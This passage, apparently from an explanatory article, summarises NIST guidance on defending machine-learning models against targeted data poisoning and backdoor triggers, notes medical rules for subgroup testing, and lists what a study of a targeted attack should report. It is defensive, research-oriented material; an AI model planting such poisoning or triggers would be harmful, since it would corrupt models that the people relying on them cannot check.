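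NIST's guidance emphasizes protecting training data more than finding failures afterwards. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and suggests controlling access to training data, cleaning and validating it, and keeping verifiable records of where it came from. NIST also mentions differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one example, but warns that this can lower accuracy. For backdoors, it lists methods that reconstruct the trigger or inspect the model, and notes that most assume a fixed trigger pattern in an image.

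Requirements for testing subgroups are more concrete in medicine. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* says that evaluating subsets of patients and images is important for US Food and Drug Administration approval. It recommends that developers mark relevant subsets in the test data, such as patient groups and scanner types, and keep the information needed to identify them. Such rules are meant to catch hidden stratification, but the same tests would expose an attack on any group they cover.

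### What a study should report

A study of a targeted attack should report at least the following:

- Accuracy on target inputs before and after the attack, with the number of target inputs. For a trigger, "before" means the clean model's accuracy on inputs with the trigger added.
- Accuracy on non-target inputs before and after the attack, measured on examples that the attacker didn't use. For a trigger meant for one class, these should include inputs from other classes that carry it.
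- The target's share of the test set and of the inputs expected in use, along with the target share of new errors for each.
- The number of clean and attacked training runs, and how much the results varied between them.
- The non-target group that lost the most accuracy, with its size, its accuracy before and after, and the number of groups examined to find it.
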